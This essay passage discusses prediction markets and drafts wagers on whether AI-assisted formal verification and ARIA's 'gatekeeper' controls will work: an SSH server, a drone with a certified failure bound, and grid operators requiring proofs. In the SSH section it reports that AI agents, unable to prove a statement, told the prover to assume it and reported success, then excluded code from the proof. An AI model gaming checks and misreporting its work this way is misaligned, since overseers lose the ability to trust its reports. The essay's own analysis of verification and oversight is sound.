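Both sites have only a few questions that bear on this dispute. Three on Manifold concern ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme:

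- Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published*
- Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*
- Manifold's *Will TA2 funding be solicited in 2025?*, about the programme's machine-learning area.

The Manifold questions *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* and *Before 2033 will the expert consensus be that formal methods* both concern software, and the second is about programs that handle cryptocurrency. Marcus's proof-conversion task appears on both Manifold (*In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*) and Metaculus (*Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*).

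| What has to happen | Probability | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a gatekeeper prototype by mid-2025. Toy problems count, but the work has to refer to ARIA's programme or similar ideas | 1% (2 July 2025) | 6 |
| A gatekeeper influenced by those ideas checks quality in a real industry, with real customers, by the end of 2025. The company has to be reasonably public about it | 15% (7 February 2026) | 10 |
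| ARIA opens a call for funding labelled TA2 in 2025, even if TA2 has changed substantially | 23% (15 December 2025) | 4 |
| A language used mainly for proofs or verification enters the top ten of the TIOBE index, a popularity ranking, before 2031 | 17% (9 May 2026) | 10 |
| Experts agree before 2033 that formal methods are the best way to avoid million-dollar exploits of smart contracts. "In theory but not in practice" does not count | 88% (December 2025) | 4 |
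| In 2029, an AI can convert at least 75% of that year's mathematics proofs on arXiv, a preprint site | 83% (9 May 2026) | 98 |
| An AI can convert arbitrary published proofs before 2030 | 95.8% (11 August 2026) | 140 |

Too few people traded the questions about ARIA for their prices to be very informative. The prototype question fell from 88% in April 2025, when it had three traders on Manifold, to 1% within three months. The deployment question was at 66% in June 2025, with six traders on Manifold. Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but an average over all its questions is little help in judging one with three traders.

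Their conditions also differ greatly from the claims in dispute. One user asked whether the gatekeeper had to control an advanced AI, since otherwise a thermostat might qualify, which would reveal little about existential risk. The question's creator replied that an ordinary quality check was enough, so a yes would have been weak evidence for the proponents. The question closed at the start of 2026, but five weeks later Manifold still listed it at 15% and unresolved.

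ARIA had evidently invited applications for its machine-learning work before it cancelled the selection. If that call opened in 2025 under the TA2 label, the answer to the TA2 question was yes, because Manifold required only a call, not an award. The price of 23% in mid-December suggests that the four traders either knew of a reason the call didn't count or weren't following the programme.

The TIOBE question has the clearest condition but is the worst test of its subject. Its creator wanted to test Kleppmann's prediction that AI will make formal verification mainstream. But if AI writes the proofs, programmers may never need to use a proof language. A company could verify all its Rust code without moving Lean up the ranking, and the question excludes verification features in ordinary languages unless they become standard practice in those languages. Lean might also enter the top ten because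 mathematicians adopt it.

The proof-conversion questions have enough participants to be taken more seriously. The price on Manifold was 70% in September 2024, with 88 traders, and had risen to 83% by May 2026. These questions resemble the item in the Marcus–Brundage bet, but the thresholds differ greatly. A system that converts exactly 75% of papers would meet Manifold's condition but have only a 0.3% chance of converting 20 out of 20. Time also affects the price. A trader who buys at 83% in May 2026 and waits until the end of 2029 earns about 5% a year if the question resolves yes, so even someone certain of the answer might prefer to trade elsewhere.

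A more basic limitation of prices is that they don't reveal how much traders disagree, which matters when the aim is to find a discriminating milestone. A price of 50% might mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the traders believe 90% and the other half 10%. Only the second case would make a good wager between two camps. A private bet at least identifies someone on each side. Expert panels, such as the one RAND surveyed, can report the full spread of opinion and the reasons for it, but their members usually lose nothing if they are wrong.

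A private bet can be combined with a public prediction market. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, the question's creator also has a private bet with Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara, in which the loser pays $1,000. Three judges, agreed in advance, will examine the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. Jaff needs a 50% chance of winning to break even, while the market price in March 2026 was 11%. Observers can therefore see that the two disagree and that other traders mostly side with the creator. The creator also trades on the question, but has promised to follow the judges' votes.

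### Choosing who decides

Most of these questions leave the final decision to the person who wrote them. The parties to a wager can choose from several ways of judging, and each suits different disputes.

| Way of judging | Disputes it can settle | Disputes it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical proof check | Whether the proof establishes the written theorem, if the checker is sound | Whether the theorem covers the right attacks, or the copies match the design |
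| Named arbiter | What the parties meant, and events they did not foresee | Technical questions beyond the arbiter's knowledge |
| Expert panel | Whether the definition of picking is adequate, and whether the attackers were credible | Questions on which the experts divide for the same reasons as the bettors |
| Open challenge | Whether these attackers could open this lock in the time allowed | Whether their method counts as picking, or a better attacker would succeed |

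A proof checker is the cheapest judge and has no stake in the result. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends that a person read the short statement at the end of an argument and the machine check the long proof behind it. This works well for a theorem about whole numbers. For a claim about a lock, however, the statement would include a model of the lock's parts and of everything a picker can do, so an expert might need weeks to read it.

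An expert panel can judge the statement, though not always precisely. Scientific American reported that AI systems answered "six to seven" of ten problems essentially correctly in the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics. A bet that they would answer at least seven correctly would have had no clear winner. The parties should therefore tell the panel how to treat partly correct answers, or choose a threshold far from the likely result.

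Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right about a hard question 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if all five are software specialists who never think of tapping on a lock's case, they are no better than one such judge. A panel for the lock should include a locksmith as well as someone who can read the proof.

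A named arbiter can settle small questions, such as whether a bent key should end a contest, more quickly than a panel can. On technical questions, a vote of Raemon's team will not help much if none of its members knows about locks. The terms of the lock bet could have let Raemon appoint an expert, paid by the parties, to decide those questions, leaving him to decide only what the parties intended.

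It matters who the judges are as well as how many there are. Manifold's *What will be true about safe AI?* asks what properties AI will have once all alignment researchers agree that it is provably safe, but the question resolves only when Yudkowsky agrees, so it could stay open forever even if everyone else did. Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* addresses the opposite danger. Its creator wrote that having to search for the exact three people who happened to think the problem solved would be "a forecasting smell". He promised that if he had to rely on his own endorsement, he would publish a full explanation that others could criticise.

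Judges should not bet on their own decisions. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* declined to trade on it for this reason. Judges should also help with the wording before anyone bets. In Manifold's *Will the first AI to get IMO gold use formal methods?*, a trader asked who would decide that an AI had won gold. He pointed out that the answer was almost certain to be yes if the decision belonged to a competition that accepted only formal proofs. The price was 69% in December 2024, so choosing such a judge could have raised it by about 30 points.

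## Three wagers drafted in full

The three wagers below are drafts for 2027 to 2030. Nobody has offered to bet on them, and their probabilities are illustrative. In all three, a neutral result returns both stakes, so vague wording does not cost one side more than the other.

### An SSH server in production

It is too late to bet that AI will produce a verified version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. F\*'s *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* describes how AI agents wrote both programs in about two weeks, for about $3,000, and proved that the programs follow a detailed specification of the protocol. Both work with OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. Project Everest set out in 2016 to produce verified replacements for such software, as Ahman et al. recall in a retrospective, but did not complete the main proof about how a TLS connection begins.

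The agents reused Everest's verified cryptography. Their programs support only one common set of options and rely on OpenSSL to validate certificates. The developers did not try to prove any cryptographic security properties, such as secrecy, and do not claim that the programs are ready for production.

Verification of SSH, the remote-login program, is less advanced. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote an SSH prototype and that the prover accepted all 1,190 statements it had to check. The prototype completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, but failed at the first encrypted packet. The SSH standard derives each key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and an agent had swapped two of them. The opening exchange succeeded anyway because it does not depend on those keys. The proof ruled out only run-time errors such as overflows,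 and it missed the swap because nobody had formally specified the order of the items.

ARIA's May 2026 call includes an SSH server among its example targets. According to the call, no existing system covered the whole network-facing part under a single machine-checked proof. Verified parsers and cryptographic routines already exist, so the target is not out of reach. More teams may attempt it, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off for proposals.

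The messaging app Signal is the best alternative. On 21 April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code in Lean, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. The first stage of the Beneficial AI Foundation's plan covers abstract models of the protocols and of attackers. Automatic checks already re-run some proofs when Signal's engineers change the core of its new post-quantum code, but Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* calls verification of the full codebase "still some distance away". Signal's support for the work is an advantage, because verified code could reach users in an ordinary update. But a judge can tell more easily whether a stranger has logged in to a server than whether a messaging app has met all its guarantees.

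Cryptographic routines alone would be too easy a target. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes work to verify new routines for the library that Windows and Azure use. Such proofs find real errors. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a routine that produces its output over several calls and could overwrite bytes it had just written. The error never appeared when a program called the routine only once. An AI agent could not complete the proof, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

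The first draft therefore takes verified cryptography for granted and concentrates on the rest of the server.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | AI makes it practical to prove the security of a whole program that strangers can reach, and the proof holds up in use |
| Condition | By 31 December 2028, someone releases an SSH server with a machine-checked proof that nobody who has not logged in can corrupt its memory, or open a session without an authorised user's credentials, whatever messages they send and whenever the server is interrupted. AI systems wrote at least nine-tenths of the proof. Throughout 2029, at least five organisations that the developers neither own nor pay use it for ordinary logins on at least 10,000 internet-facing machines. A $250,000 bounty is open to anyone, and nobody demonstrates a break, for the bounty or otherwise |
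| Exclusions | Stolen credentials, wrong settings and physical access. The proof may trust the operating system, compiler, processor, proof checker and separately verified cryptography |
| Date of result | 31 January 2030 |
| Judge | An engineer whom neither side employs rebuilds the proof. A panel of an SSH developer, a proof specialist and a server administrator decides the rest |
| Neutral outcome | A break whose cause lies in a trusted part, or early withdrawal of the bounty |

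The condition mentions interruptions because an SSH server must handle several events at once, and a timing mistake can let an attacker in. The engineer should rebuild the proof with every check switched on. Symbolic Software found false proofs in Cryspen's libraries that the build system had accepted because it did not check them by default. ARIA requires its teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so an outsider could re-check any server its programme produces.

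Someone has to complete the proof, enough organisations have to use the server, and it has to survive the year.

| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Proponent | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and server by the end of 2028 | 90% | 80% |
| Enough organisations use it | 50% | 50% |
| It survives 2029 | 90% | 75% |
| All three | 40.5% | 30% |

A success has a likelihood ratio of 1.35 and a miss has one of 0.85. An undecided observer would move from 50% to 57% after a success, or to 46% after a miss. The second step is the least likely, and neither side has special insight into it. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, points out that legacy systems and the need to keep services running delay even fixes for known bugs. Replacing a whole login server is a bigger change than fixing a bug.

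The easiest way to satisfy the wording is to move the login decision into the operating system, whose correctness can be assumed in the proof. Philipp's agents did something similar. When they could not prove a statement about one cryptographic routine, they told the prover to assume it and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, they marked code in many places as outside the proof, so the prover relied on a description of that code without checking the code itself. A developer could install unverified login code as a system library, describe it as approving only authorised users, and prove everything else. If the library held up for the year, the proponent would win without proving the property that matters most.

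Philipp could not ban all unverified code, because network connections need some. The repaired wording therefore lists what is allowed: "The proof may trust the operating system only for network connections, files, clocks, random numbers and starting programs. All code that decides whether a login is valid lies inside the proof."

### A drone with a proved bound on failure

The second wager needs a machine that can repeat a short task thousands of times in changing conditions. A drone landing outdoors is suitable, and it resembles Dickson's example of the Mars lander.

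One way to prove a bound on failure is a *supermartingale certificate*. It gives every state of the drone a danger score *V*, which is never negative and is at least 1 in any state that counts as a failure. The proof has to show that, from any state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the present score. It follows that

probability of failure ≤ *V*(starting state).

Suppose the starting score is 0.001, and scoring stops as soon as a landing fails. The average score at the end can't be more than 0.001. Every failed landing ends with a score of at least 1, so the chance of failure is at most one in 1,000. An AI system can search for a suitable score, for instance by training a neural network to calculate it.

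The proof's weak point is the average, which it calculates from a model of the wind, motors and sensors. Suppose the score can actually rise by 1% per step on average, and the drone makes ten decisions a second during a 30-second landing. Over those 300 steps the bound grows by a factor of 1.01^300, or about 20, so the proof guarantees only that the drone fails at most about 1 time in 50. The drone may fail less often, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect that.

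ARIA lists active projects on such certificates at the University of Birmingham and on certifying AI agents in the world at the University of Oxford. It wants its theory teams to define modelling languages, so a drone would need separate funding. ARIA's 2026 thesis describes a suitable design, in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system. But ARIA has put its call for physical applications to another use, so the draft counts only if somebody registers an attempt.

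| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Engineers can model part of the physical world well enough for a proved bound on failure to hold in reality |
| Condition | By 31 December 2029, the team publishes a machine-checked proof that a named drone with a neural controller fails at most once in 1,000 landings, at any outdoor site that fits a published description and in any average wind up to 8 metres per second. A failure means hitting something, landing more than a metre from the mark, or landing too hard to fly again. During 2030, the skeptic chooses the sites and times for 5,000 landings within these limits. The proponent wins if no more than one fails |
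| Exclusions | Deliberate interference, and average wind above the limit as measured at the site. Gusts, worn motors and faulty sensors are not excuses |
| Dates | A team with at least £3 million registers before it starts work, and no later than 30 June 2028. The result is due on 31 December 2030 |
| Judge | A proof specialist checks the theorem, and a flight-test company that neither side employs counts the failures |
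| Neutral outcome | Nobody registers, the funder withdraws, or between two and ten landings fail |

The skeptic wins if the team produces no valid proof in time or if at least eleven landings fail. If the bound is true, the chance of eleven or more failures is at most 1.4%. If the real failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, the chance of one failure or none is at most 4%. Two to ten failures would not clearly confirm or refute the bound. If the drone's real failure rate is one-tenth of the bound, the proponent has about a 91% chance of winning.

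Letting the skeptic choose the conditions is fair because the theorem's bound is meant to cover every site and wind within the limits. If the theorem is true, the chance of eleven failures is at most 1.4%, even if the skeptic picks the windiest permitted afternoons and the most awkward gardens. Giving the skeptic this choice also prevents a proponent from collecting thousands of successes on calm mornings.

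Once somebody has registered, the two sides might give these probabilities:

| Result | Proponent | Skeptic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent wins | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| Neutral | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Skeptic wins | 40% | 75% | 0.53 |

An undecided observer would move to 77% if the proponent won and to 35% if the skeptic won. The skeptic's 15% allows for the drone landing well for ordinary reasons, since good engineers can build reliable machines with poor models if they test them enough. But the team also has to prove a useful bound before the flights, and a skeptic would expect most teams to fail at the modelling.

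The easiest way to game the condition is to avoid landing. The condition counts failed landings but doesn't limit how long the drone may wait, so whenever the air is rough, the backup controller could take it up and keep it there until the wind drops. The guarantee would be true, but customers would not get their parcels. Even an honest team might end up with such a drone, because a very cautious model makes almost every landing look dangerous.

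The repaired wording adds: "The drone must touch down within five minutes of each order. The proponent loses if the drone refuses or exceeds this limit more than 250 times in total." The drone could still avoid the hardest 5% of landings, which seems reasonable for a machine with a cautious backup.

### Grid operators that require a proof

ARIA now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the third draft asks whether operators will adopt them without one.

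ARIA's cybersecurity call proposes two components that could help. The first is a verified output path that sends every message, tool request and physical command from an AI system through a fixed series of checks. A proof would show that no command can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are correct. ARIA says existing products run similar checks without such a proof. The second is a runtime that gives an AI agent unforgeable tokens for the tools and files it may use, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains no further powers. The seL4 kernel already provides a basis for this, but ARIA says the main gap is a layer designed for AI agents.

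Both components would control whether a command gets through, but an operator also needs a theorem about what the command will do. Companies that run high-voltage electricity grids are suitable operators because they already have detailed models and plan for the loss of any single line. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use, a checker could confirm that a command is safe by comparing the flow on every line with its limit, once for each line that might fail. For a grid with 1,000 lines, that is about a million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can make in well under a second.

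| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Operators will choose to let AI act on critical systems only behind checked proofs |
| Condition | Throughout 2030, at least half of the electricity transmission operators in Britain and the European Union that let an AI system change power flows without a person approving each order also require a machine-checked proof about each order before it takes effect |
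| Exclusions | Simulations, trials that do not affect the live grid, and AI systems that only advise staff |
| Date of result | 30 June 2031, on the facts at the end of 2030 |
| Judge | A retired energy regulator whom both sides accept, advised by a proof specialist. They question every operator and inspect the written rules of those that claim to require proofs |
| Neutral outcome | Fewer than four operators let an AI system act in this way, or a law forces operators to require proofs |

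The first neutral outcome covers the case where operators keep AI away from the controls, which would be weak evidence of whether they value proofs. The second keeps legislation out of the bet, though the two sides could bet separately on whether such a law will pass.

If at least four operators let AI act, a proponent might give a 20% chance that half of them will require proofs, and a skeptic 5%. The likelihood ratio, proponent to skeptic, is then 4 for a success and 0.84 for a miss. Many proponents would decline to bet on success even at good odds, since they seldom predict that operators will require proofs. ARIA gives one reason for doubt, which is that an operator or regulator who receives a proof from somebody else needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use.

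An operator could most easily satisfy the condition by proving only that each order has the right format, comes from an authorised agent and has passed through all the filters. These would each count as "a machine-checked proof about each order", but the AI system could still black out a city with a properly formatted command. ARIA's output path would be a useful product, but by itself it would allow such a command.

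The repaired condition specifies the theorem: "The proof establishes that, in a model of the grid that the judge has read, the order leaves no line above its limit, even if any single line then fails." The judge can test this by submitting a hundred orders that break the rule and checking that the system rejects them all. The condition still doesn't test whether the model matches the grid, but the claim is about what operators will require.

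### Which draft would move an observer most

The three drafts differ in how likely they are to produce a result that counts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a team registers a drone, and a 25% chance that both at least four grid operators let AI act and no law settles the matter. The SSH bet almost always counts. If the observer treats a bet that never comes into force as no evidence, the drafts compare as follows.

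| | SSH server | Drone | Grid operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's confidence after success | 57% | 77% | 80% |
| Observer's confidence after a miss | 46% | 35% | 46% |
| Expected information if the bet counts | 0.009 bits | 0.11 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Chance that the bet counts | nearly 100% | 30% | 25% |
| Expected information on signing | 0.009 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.01 bits |

The result of the drone wager would change an informed observer's mind the most. Anyone who has followed the recent work on TLS already expects AI to prove things about network software, so the SSH result would mainly show how quickly administrators replace their login servers. A success on the grid wager would be slightly more persuasive than one on the drone wager, but the observer gives it only about a one in eight chance even if the bet counts, and a failure could simply mean that proofs were inconvenient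 or expensive. The drone wager tests whether a world model can be good enough, the question on which Omohundro and Ammann differ most clearly from Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson.

This ranking depends on the skeptic's doubts about the drone. A skeptic who expected ordinary good engineering to get the drone through the test might give the proponent a 30% chance of winning and himself a 60% chance. The expected information would then fall to about 0.03 bits after registration and 0.01 bits on signing, so the three drafts would be about equally informative at the start. The proponent should ask for the skeptic's probability before anyone spends £3 million on a drone.

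If the skeptic wins, the judge should also publish how. Suppose the proponent's 40% chance of losing consists of 35% for having no valid proof in time and 5% for a proved bound that turns out to be false, while the skeptic puts the same two outcomes at 50% and 25%, for a total of 75%. A missing proof would lower the observer's confidence from 50% to 41%, since the team might have needed only another year. A drone that crashed eleven times despite its proof would lower it from 50% to 17%.
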